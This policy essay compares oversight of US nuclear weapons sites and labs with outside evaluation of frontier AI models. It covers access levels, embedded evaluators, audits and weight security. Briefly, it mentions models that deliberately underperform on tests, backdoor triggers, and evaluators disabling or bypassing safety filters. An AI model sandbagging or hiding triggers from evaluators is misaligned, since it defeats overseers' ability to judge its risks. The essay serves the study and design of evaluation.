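In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2025) told Congress that the Department of Energy had not refused any of its requests in the previous six months. By January 2026 the board was complaining of delays. On 10 March two senior officials, one from the National Nuclear Security Administration and one from the department's clean-up office, told site managers to withhold information if a request seemed to fall outside the board's authority, and to refer the request to headquarters. They also told managers not to give the board any draft standards or internal deliberations.

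In July, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals and called its access problems the most significant in its history. Five of the refusals concerned the Nevada National Security Site, where scientists run subcritical experiments, which test plutonium with explosives but stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

| What the board asked for | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call is only for NNSA and its contractors |
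| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge | They contain deliberative information |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | They are strictly for internal use |
| The schedule of subcritical experiments | It goes beyond the board's mission |

NNSA also stopped supporting the board's review of the electrical testers at Pantex on 11 March, while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. It had not answered by July, so the review could not go ahead. Some department officials argued that they did not have to respond to certain requests because the board had no quorum, but the board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

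The department has some reasonable arguments. The board's authority covers defence nuclear facilities, and not every building on a weapons site is one. Officials may also give less candid advice if they expect outsiders to read their drafts. But Congress had already rejected the department's position on drafts. The March instructions also cited the rule that excludes weapon safety from the board's functions but omitted the next sentence of the law, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs.

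The Nevada field office started blacking out the parts of its reports that it considered outside the jurisdiction of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The board objects that the missing passages may matter for safety, but it can't demonstrate this without seeing them. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) records a meeting with the office's lawyer about the refusals. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that in November the board still could not see unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or the site's databases.

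The public has also lost access to the board's weekly and monthly site reports, which the board stopped posting in the summer of 2026 while it worked with the department on how to review documents for sensitive information (Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). At the time, the department was speeding up weapons production and had relaxed some safety standards, including limits on radiation exposure, according to a Seattle Times article quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026).

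### What overseers gain from a clearance

Overseers with clearances and a right of entry can investigate the causes of problems. After workers at Pantex complained about how the plant checked the quality of weapon safety components, the board formally investigated and in October 2025 listed 19 ways to improve safety. An inspector allowed to see only covered objects and agreed readings would have had little chance of finding these.

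Long experience at a site also makes it harder for a host to withdraw access quietly. The board's staff had attended NNSA's planning meetings on site infrastructure for a decade, so they knew what they were losing when NNSA stopped inviting them. A visiting inspector might never have known the meetings took place. The twelve members of Congress who may hear of a waived programme are in a weaker position, because they can't easily tell whether another programme exists that nobody has mentioned.

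The legal right of entry is valuable mainly because Congress can enforce it, though enforcement takes time. The right also does not make anyone follow the overseers' advice. SRS Watch, a campaign group, reported that a fire at Savannah River National Laboratory in October 2026 released radioactive material, and that the board had warned about fire suppression problems there.

The most serious weakness is probably that cleared overseers depend on the host for information. They work largely from documents, meetings and briefings that the host provides, and the A-12 programme shows how an optimistic manager can mislead everyone above them. IAEA inspectors see much less of an enrichment plant than the board sees of Pantex, but they weigh cylinders and take swipe samples themselves. Technical review by outside scientists can help if they are free to do their own calculations.

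The public can do little to check the overseers' work. When the board posted its weekly reports, local residents and journalists could compare them with workers' accounts. For a waived programme, they may have nothing to compare. If the few members of Congress who know about it never object, the public can't tell whether they found nothing wrong, did not understand the briefing or were not allowed to speak.

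## Expert review inside the weapons laboratories

The US weapons laboratories have to judge, for example, whether a forty-year-old warhead would still explode as designed. Few people outside the laboratories could check the answer, so the laboratories bring in specialists who did not do the work, including scientists from a rival laboratory and university professors with clearances. These reviewers can repeat a calculation and find any mistakes in it, which a senator who has only had a briefing cannot do.

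The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that, until then, a test could show whether a design worked. Designers now depend on computer simulations, old test data and smaller experiments, so a wrong assumption could survive for years unless another expert notices it.

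### The yearly assessment of the stockpile

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive in each warhead. Sandia designs most of the other parts, including those that arm and fire it. A law passed in December 2002 requires the head of each laboratory to assess, every year, the warhead types that laboratory is responsible for. The commander of Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, makes a separate assessment. Each of them must also state whether resolving any problem requires an underground nuclear test.

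Each laboratory head must use at least one red team, a group of experts who challenge the assessment. Each team must include people from both of the other laboratories. The results then go to the President and Congress on a timetable set by the U.S. Code.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December | The laboratory heads and the Strategic Command chief submit their reports |
| 1 February | The Secretaries of Defense and Energy send the reports to the President |
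| 15 March | The President forwards them to Congress |
| 30 March | If the President has not done so, the laboratory heads and the Strategic Command chief brief the defence committees themselves |

The two Secretaries may add comments to the reports but may not change them. The red team's findings are less protected, because the team reports to the head of the laboratory it has criticised. The head's report must discuss the findings but needs to include only a "concise summary" of them. Everything that goes to the President and Congress under this law is classified, so the public can't compare the summary with the original.

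NNSA, which oversees and pays for all three laboratories, may also set up teams from one design laboratory to evaluate the other's warheads. Under the law, these teams receive all the data from underground tests and from routine checks on stored weapons, and must do their own calculations and experiments. In 1996 and 1997, before the law existed, two separate teams did this kind of review of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The laboratories then replaced the exercise with smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome.

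Since 2008, Los Alamos and Livermore have checked each other's warheads through the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. The director responsible for a warhead chooses the issues, and a team at the other laboratory studies them with its own computer models and reports to that director. No funding depends on the result, which the National Academies thought made the exchanges more constructive.

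In an earlier competition to design a replacement warhead, each laboratory criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by Pentagon and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but the laboratories came away resentful and still distrusted NNSA years later. Private reviews probably get more honest answers, but they leave it to the director to decide what to do about a serious criticism.

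### How independent a rival laboratory can be

Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. When their results agree, a mistake in one laboratory's code is unlikely to be the reason. But they also share a good deal, including the records of old tests, and a mistake in any of it could mislead both.

If each laboratory has a 10% chance of missing a defect and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If half of that 10% comes from a shared error, both will miss it a little over 5% of the time, so the second review removes about half of the risk instead of nine tenths. The National Academies reported concern that the laboratories were becoming more alike as staff moved between them and NNSA encouraged them to share codes. The Academies advised the directors to watch who sat on review panels.

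NNSA sponsors both Livermore and Los Alamos, which matters less when one laboratory checks the other's calculations than when either is asked whether a programme is necessary. A Livermore physicist has good professional reasons to find a flaw in a Los Alamos simulation, but neither laboratory has much reason to argue that NNSA should spend less on work that supports them both.

Outside reviewers sometimes find problems that the laboratories have missed. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year. About half are internal, and at Los Alamos and Livermore roughly a quarter include someone from outside NNSA's weapons complex. One reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found a mathematical error in a Sandia safety mechanism that Sandia's own reviews had missed. The laboratories chose such examples themselves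 when the National Academies asked about the value of review, so the examples don't show how often outsiders find problems.

### How JASON works

JASON is further removed from the laboratories. About 20 physicists founded it in 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters, and it has always chosen its own members, who can stay for decades. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports 30 to 40 members, most of them leading academics and all with top-secret clearances. By 2026 JASON had about 70.

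JASON's members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. Government agencies pay for the studies and propose the questions, which JASON's head helps to shape. JASON accepts only specific questions that it can answer from scientific principles and does not advise on policy. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, manages the contract. The contractor's duties include running a secure facility, handling clearances and controlling classified documents, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

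JASON lost a major sponsor by defending its right to choose its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told JASON to admit three particular people. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. DARPA had provided nearly half of JASON's budget and had also been the channel for its other contracts. A more senior Pentagon office then took JASON on. Agencies have other, more accommodating advisers, and some officials told Finkbeiner that they went to JASON only when they really wanted the answer.

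Between half and three quarters of JASON's studies were classified in 2011. For a classified study that interests the public, JASON may also write a short unclassified summary, but the sponsoring agency controls the summary's release. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Department of Agriculture had refused to release even an unclassified JASON report on estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations.

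### How long a plutonium core lasts

The best-documented example of this kind of review concerns the pit, the plutonium core of a warhead's first stage. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so only 0.3% of it decays in a century. But each decay knocks thousands of atoms out of place and leaves a little helium in the metal. Some of this damage repairs itself. Scientists study what a very old pit might be like by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster, to the metal and examining it after a few years.

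A pit's lifetime is the age at which these changes reduce the weapon's margin too far. The margin is the gap between the performance designers expect and the minimum the weapon needs. A hypothetical warhead starts with a margin of 10 units, loses 0.05 units a year, and counts as reliable while its margin is larger than the uncertainty in the calculation. If the uncertainty is 5 units, the pit lasts (10 − 5)/0.05 = 100 years. If it is 6 units, the pit lasts 80 years. The estimate can therefore change by decades when scientists become more or less sure of their models, even if the plutonium ages at the same rate.

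Laboratory scientists once expected pits to last 45 to 60 years. In November 2006, NNSA announced that Los Alamos and Livermore had raised their estimate to at least 85 years for most pits (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2006). Congress had also ordered an outside review, which went to JASON. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, had asked one of the state's senators for a law requiring such a review by a contractor with the necessary clearances.

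JASON concluded that most pit types would last more than 100 years. NNSA reported that the laboratories had proposed fixes for the rest or were already making them. The laboratories' figure of 85 years and JASON's figure of 100 were both minimums, so both could be right. The detailed studies are classified, so outsiders can't trace the source of the 15-year difference. But the public did learn that two groups with access to the secret data agreed that most pits would last decades longer than the old estimates suggested.

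### The 2019 letter

A Senate committee later asked for another JASON assessment. The request was too broad to complete in one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would write a short letter first and do a full study later if it seemed necessary. NNSA (2020) explained this arrangement when it sent the letter to Congress.

JASON found no impending problem in the stockpile, but thought the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority since 2006. It also warned that the computer codes might not be valid for very old pits. The letter gave no new lifetime estimate, and JASON put its formal findings and recommendation in a secret appendix.

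In its questions to JASON, NNSA largely assumed that the United States would make new pits, and it did not ask whether ageing made them necessary. The country had made few since 1989, and in 2018 NNSA had adopted a plan to make 80 a year. In one of its two questions, it asked what else would be prudent "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". JASON still urged NNSA to restart production "as expeditiously as possible", because rebuilding the factories would take so long that some pits would reach 80 years old even if all went well. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA later used JASON's letter to help justify its plans.

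An AI company that writes its evaluators' questions would have the same influence. Even completely independent experts may never address the question outsiders care about most.

### The 2026 study and its blacked-out summary

In its spending law for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered a full study of plutonium ageing, which JASON finished in March 2026. By then, NNSA was halfway through a ten-year research plan begun in 2021. According to JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), experiments since 2010 have found gradual changes in the metal, but they "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON expected the laboratories to have updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030. It was wary of statistical analyses of old data collected for purposes other than studying ageing, and wanted outside experts to review such analyses rigorously.

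In July 2026, NNSA responded to a freedom of information request from the Union of Concerned Scientists by releasing the two-page summary with all of its findings blacked out. The document had "Unclassified" in its title, and NNSA cited the exemption for internal deliberations, not the one for classified information. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that the findings might not support NNSA's case for new pits. NNSA released the complete summary on 7 August but still withheld the full report.

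A lot of money depends on how people read those two pages. NNSA provisionally estimates that the Savannah River pit factory, one of two it plans, will cost $25 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the findings cast doubt on any urgent need to replace ageing pits. But JASON also recommended establishing production capabilities that "may be needed" if ageing causes problems later. The summary therefore weakens the case for building a factory quickly more than the case for building one at all.

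The blacked-out text contained nothing that could have helped a foreign weapons designer, as NNSA effectively conceded by releasing it three weeks later. A review that protects secrets therefore needs a rule about who decides what to publish. If the sponsor can withhold unclassified findings as well as secret ones, the public may hear about a review only when it suits the sponsor.

### Reviews by the National Academies

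The National Academies, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government on science, have stronger rules on publication. The Federal Advisory Committee Act bars an agency from using an Academies study if the agency managed or controlled the committee that wrote it. The Academies must also publish the final report, or a shortened version if the full text contains information exempt from disclosure. Panels that work with secret material need members with security clearances, and the government checks their drafts for classified information before publication.

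The security review protects secrets, but it can delay a report and may leave readers with a conclusion without the evidence for it. But the duty to publish at least a shortened version makes it harder for a sponsor to suppress everything, as NNSA tried to do with JASON's summary.

The 2015 study of peer review at the weapons laboratories shows how hard it is to find reviewers who are both expert and independent. Congress ordered the study and the Department of Energy paid for it. The panel visited and heard from all three laboratories, and nine outside experts commented on its draft. Most panel members came from universities or companies, according to the National Academies' published list.

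One member, Michael Anastasio, had directed both Livermore and Los Alamos. He was running Los Alamos in 2008, when the directors set up the cross-checking process that the panel later praised. A panel without former insiders would have been in a better position to criticise the process, though the praise may well have been deserved, and few people understand such a process as well as someone who has used it.

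### The attempt to end JASON's contract

JASON depends on a contract, whereas the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a legal right of access. Before 2019, the Pentagon had a broad agreement with MITRE that other agencies could also use to order JASON studies. In spring 2019, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, under Mike Griffin, refused to renew it. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the department had not ruled out consulting the group again.

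NNSA kept JASON operating with a temporary contract that covered only NNSA's own studies, according to Exchange Monitor. JASON therefore depended on the agency whose plans it was assessing when it finished its 2019 letter on pits. There is no public evidence that this affected the letter, in which JASON criticised the priority given to research on ageing, but a reviewer in that position has an obvious reason to be careful about criticising the agency.

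Congress then directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon requested no money for it in fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for overhead costs. In 2021 the Pentagon signed a new contract with MITRE, worth up to $47 million.

That contract allowed orders until 27 August 2026. In May, the Pentagon asked which research centres might want to manage JASON next, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. An order worth up to $7 million supports JASON from March 2026 to the end of February 2027. The order came from the research and engineering office, which had dropped JASON in 2019.

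JASON survived in 2002 because a more senior office stepped in, and in 2019 because NNSA and Congress did. These rescues suggest that it has supporters in government, but they also show that one official could put the group at risk by letting a contract lapse, without having to dispute any of its findings.

### What reviewers checked and what they took on trust

A team from a rival design laboratory can examine the evidence most directly. It has its own models and can run experiments, so it has some chance of noticing errors in another laboratory's measurements. JASON's members can check whether a conclusion follows from the data, and they may notice that an experiment doesn't answer the question. But for plutonium ageing they relied on the laboratories' data.

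In 2006, JASON examined the results that Los Alamos and Livermore had produced for their own estimate. In 2019, the laboratories gave it only a brief presentation of their research programme, and JASON noted that a detailed assessment would require more information. For the 2026 study, it used information from the laboratories, a military planning document and reports by another NNSA advisory committee. If a laboratory had left out awkward measurements, JASON might well have missed the omission. An AI evaluator who receives only a company's test results would be in a similar position to JASON, while one who can run tests on the weights would be closer to a Livermore team checking a Los Alamos warhead.

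Outsiders with less access have still improved the work. For years Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much plutonium ageing mattered. According to the National Academies, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a new way to use the evidence, and both laboratories adopted it.

No warhead design is publicly known to have leaked through a red team, a JASON study or a National Academies review. The proven spies at Los Alamos, such as Klaus Fuchs in the 1940s, worked there rather than reviewing it from outside. The best-known leak about JASON itself came in 1971, when the Pentagon Papers revealed its work on the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked them, was not a JASON member.

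Theft by a reviewer could stay hidden as long as theft by an inspector, so this record doesn't prove that nothing leaked. It is still more relevant to white-box access than the IAEA's record, because many of these reviewers worked directly with the secrets. They were also a small group whom the government had vetted and could prosecute. Even the British reviewers came from a close ally with which the United States has shared weapons information under a treaty since 1958. The record is therefore encouraging about admitting cleared experts from the host's own country, but much less so about admitting experts from a rival.

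## What outside evaluators of AI models can see today

In December 2025, most outside evaluators of AI models had no more access than an ordinary customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that a few could test models early or see more than customers could, usually under confidential contracts. Companies took part voluntarily, so evaluators depended on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Since then, Anthropic has given one group of evaluators desks in its offices, and the gap between the best and worst access has become very wide.

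### Three levels of access

Companies and evaluators have lacked common terms for these differences. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to study it, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

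| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read the answers and the model's written reasoning, switch safety filters off, and test versions from earlier in training or without training to refuse | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
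| AL2 (grey-box) | Retrain the model on their own data, change how it chooses words, and see the probability of each word and the filters' responses | The tools and settings the model will have in use, and how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal states, retrain it towards a goal they define, and test the filters separately | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the rules on staff access | More than 20 |

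With AL1 access, evaluators can ask a model how to make a dangerous pathogen, then switch off the filters and ask again to see whether the answer contains more information. Charnock and colleagues expect such tests to find mainly obvious problems. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and for new models that pose little risk.

AL2 lets evaluators retrain a model to draw out abilities that prompting misses. It also lets them measure rare behaviour more precisely. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice test once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing that answer, but the word probabilities would show how likely it is on the first attempt. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.

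With AL3 access, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test, or alter its internal states to bring out behaviour that no prompt has produced. This level might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's results. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private.

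AL3 does not require a company to hand over a copy of the weights. Evaluators could work on site or through an interface to the company's servers. A company can also mix levels, for example by allowing deep access to the model while disclosing little about its training. But extensive information cannot fully make up for shallow access. Evaluators who had seen all the training data but could only send prompts might still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

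### What evaluators received in 2025

Evaluators usually had little time. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

Most evaluators used the model through the company's online interface, so the weights stayed on the company's machines. Evaluators also had to take much of the company's information on trust. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR learned about as much from this attestation as an inspector would from the green light on an information barrier, but an inspector can at least try to authenticate the barrier.

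Government institutes saw more, at least of the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. They also shared details of the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses. According to Brundage and colleagues, some government evaluators also saw models' written reasoning and internal company documents.

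Companies have also given outsiders parts of AL2, letting some of them retrain a model on the outsiders' own data, adjust how it chooses words or see word probabilities. But Charnock and colleagues defined AL2 by combining kinds of access given on separate occasions, so possibly no evaluator has had all of it at once.

Public reports often left out how evaluators had tested the models, and sometimes who the evaluators were. Readers told only that a company had consulted "external experts" could not ask those experts whether they had had enough time.

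### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He wanted them to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

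On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. That need not include the model weights, because a company with good security would stop most of its own employees from copying them.

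The publication terms are less restrictive than those of many classified reviews. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published a report under these terms on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

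METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

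JASON had no such protection when NNSA blacked out its findings on plutonium. METR's readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned. But METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether it supports the conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to provide evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture but said that pooled or government funding would be better.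 A firm that expects years of income from a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

OpenAI has been expanding its work with outside evaluators too. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests. More access will not resolve the doubts about the science. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

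In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the law require what Anthropic had begun voluntarily. The essay outlines five principles for legislation on frontier AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the third as "Embedded Evaluators With Employee-Like Access". This principle remains a proposal, and Amodei has a stake in it because a law would make competitors accept a burden that Anthropic already carries.

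Amodei compared these evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The resident inspectors of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board are an equally close precedent, but they have a legal right of access. METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. A legal right would make it much harder for a company to end the arrangement after an embarrassing report, though it would not settle every dispute about documents.

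### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act for models that may pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal parts and to versions without safeguards.

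Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside evaluators had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released more than two months after the Code appeared. That was not necessarily a breach, because the 20-day standard does not cover every evaluation, but it shows how far practice was from that standard.

The Code is much vaguer about what evaluators may see. It calls for "appropriate" access without specifying which methods each risk requires. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and infer that signatories must provide at least AL1. They concede that others could read the Code differently, and that a company could follow best practice and still fall short of it.

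Best practice also depends partly on what developers already accept. If every company gave evaluators little access, a regulator would find it hard to argue that best practice required more.

### The RUSI taskforce

Companies often give security as their reason for restricting access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to work out which kinds of access create which dangers. They wrote the report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the authors drew on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff.

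Google, which supported the project, develops frontier models and so has an interest in how dangerous outside access seems. Hurel and colleagues nevertheless reject blanket restrictions and argue for security measures that fit each kind of access.

They identify seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model, including by training a copy on its answers
- reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the company built it
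- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues treat harmful use of the model, which they call weaponisation, as a possible result of the other threats. The report's summary has six kinds of access, but the full matrix has eight rows. For each combination of access and threat, they rate severity as high if the access is a primary means of carrying out the threat, medium if it helps substantially, and low if its contribution is limited or indirect.

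| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Bypassing safeguards |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, to change | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; harmful use; continuing access |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | None |
| Training data | Reconstruction; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
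| Tools and outside connections | Continuing access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen login details; continuing access |

Even letting someone send prompts to a model carries a medium risk of theft, because they could train an imitation on enough of its answers. Hurel and colleagues therefore object to treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous. They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall.

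The ratings do not measure how much damage a leak would do. Accidental exposure is rated equally high for evaluation results and the model's internals, although a company could recover far more easily from a leaked test report than from leaked weights. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Few of their examples involve evaluators, partly because companies disclose so few incidents.

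Their proposed controls will look familiar to anyone who has followed nuclear inspections:

- Technical controls include work areas from which nobody can export data, secure enclaves (protected hardware that shields data while a computer processes it), and login details that expire automatically.
- Procedural controls include background checks on evaluators, records of each session and checks that access has ended.
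- Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours.

Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls and would share most of the rest with evaluators. This gives the company the same advantage a host has when it supplies the instrument for a warhead inspection. The controls mainly address the company's concerns, and it can be confident that its enclave leaks nothing. But the evaluator also needs to know that the model inside is the one the company will release.

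The list has no separate entry for tampering, which is surprising because Hurel and colleagues rate that risk high when an evaluator can change the model. One of the listed safeguards, retraining only an isolated copy, would help. The framework also leaves out government evaluators, such as the UK institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A company would need further rules for visitors who could share what they learned with an intelligence service.

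### Audits of whole companies

Testing a model cannot show whether a company guards its weights properly or listens to its safety staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed audits that would also cover security, computing hardware and how a company makes decisions. Auditors could interview staff and examine model internals, training records and how the company allocates computing power. Only some members of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

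Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. AAL-1 matches the best practice of late 2025, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They want the leading companies to move soon to AAL-2, where auditors see more private information and rely less on company statements. METR's current access at Anthropic looks like a step in that direction.

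At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The IAEA tries to do something close to this for declared uranium. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and they want companies and governments to pay for research and trials so that the methods exist when someone needs them.

Private auditors would do most of the audits, under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and they do not want to concentrate power over AI in one institution. A supervisory body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The public would receive a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full text. Findings would lapse when the conditions behind them changed, since a company can alter a model within days of an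 audit.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company whose auditors missed a huge fraud, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urge work on other ways to pay for audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would probably gain business from the plan, though these co-authors also know better than most people how little evaluators normally see.

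### Copies of the weights outside the developer

Companies have reason to be careful about sharing weights with outsiders, because two well-known leaks began that way. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a business Mistral had shared it with.

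Neither leak came from a safety audit. Meta was giving LLaMA to researchers in general, though Hurel and colleagues describe the release as safety and security work. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish note that the Mistral model had gone to business partners who were developing applications. They still consider the cases relevant, because an auditor who received the weights could leak them in the same way.

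The risk of a leak depends heavily on the number of recipients. If 100 recipients each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With six recipients, it would be about 6%. There would probably be few auditors, and a company could vet them more carefully than a long list of researchers.

Volkov and colleagues proposed that auditors work in secure reading rooms modelled on those where governments handle intelligence. Auditors would hand over their phones and belongings at the door. Guards would protect the room, shielding would block sound and radio signals, and staff would regularly search for hidden devices. Inside, auditors could examine the model freely, but they could not take paper or storage devices out. Enrichment plants treat their albums of reference photographs in much the same way.

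This is still only a proposal. Volkov and colleagues thought that rooms in universities or cities with many AI companies could be worth the cost, which they did not calculate. They also did not know whether working there would slow auditors down by a fifth or by a factor of ten. A room would need powerful computers or a connection to the company's. If it held a copy of the weights, it would be another place to defend against spies.

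A cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop that connects to the company's system but cannot print or attach a storage device. An auditor could still copy what appeared on the screen, but only slowly.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories to use, and it installed the weights that year. The agreement shows that a company will let its weights leave its own buildings when the host is a government laboratory with armed guards and cleared staff. It does not show that OpenAI would accept an inspection, because the scientists use the model for research. Evaluators with clearances could in principle test a model on such a machine, much as Livermore's scientists check warheads from Los Alamos.

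## Why a leak of model weights differs from a leak at an inspected plant

A state that lets inspectors into an enrichment plant risks losing uranium or the design of its centrifuges. When an AI company lets evaluators work with its model weights, it risks the theft of a file, which a thief can copy as easily as a centrifuge design and use much sooner.

| | Enriched uranium | Centrifuge design | Model weights |
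|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner has left | Less uranium | Everything | Everything |
| How it gets out | In a heavy container | On paper, in a photograph or partly from memory | Over a network or on a small drive |
| What the thief still needs | A bomb design, and often more enrichment | Precision factories, special materials and uranium | AI chips, software and people who can run them |
| Time before it is useful | Weeks to about a year | Many years | Days to weeks |
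| What may give the thief away | Missing material, radiation | Orders for unusual parts, a new plant | Very little |

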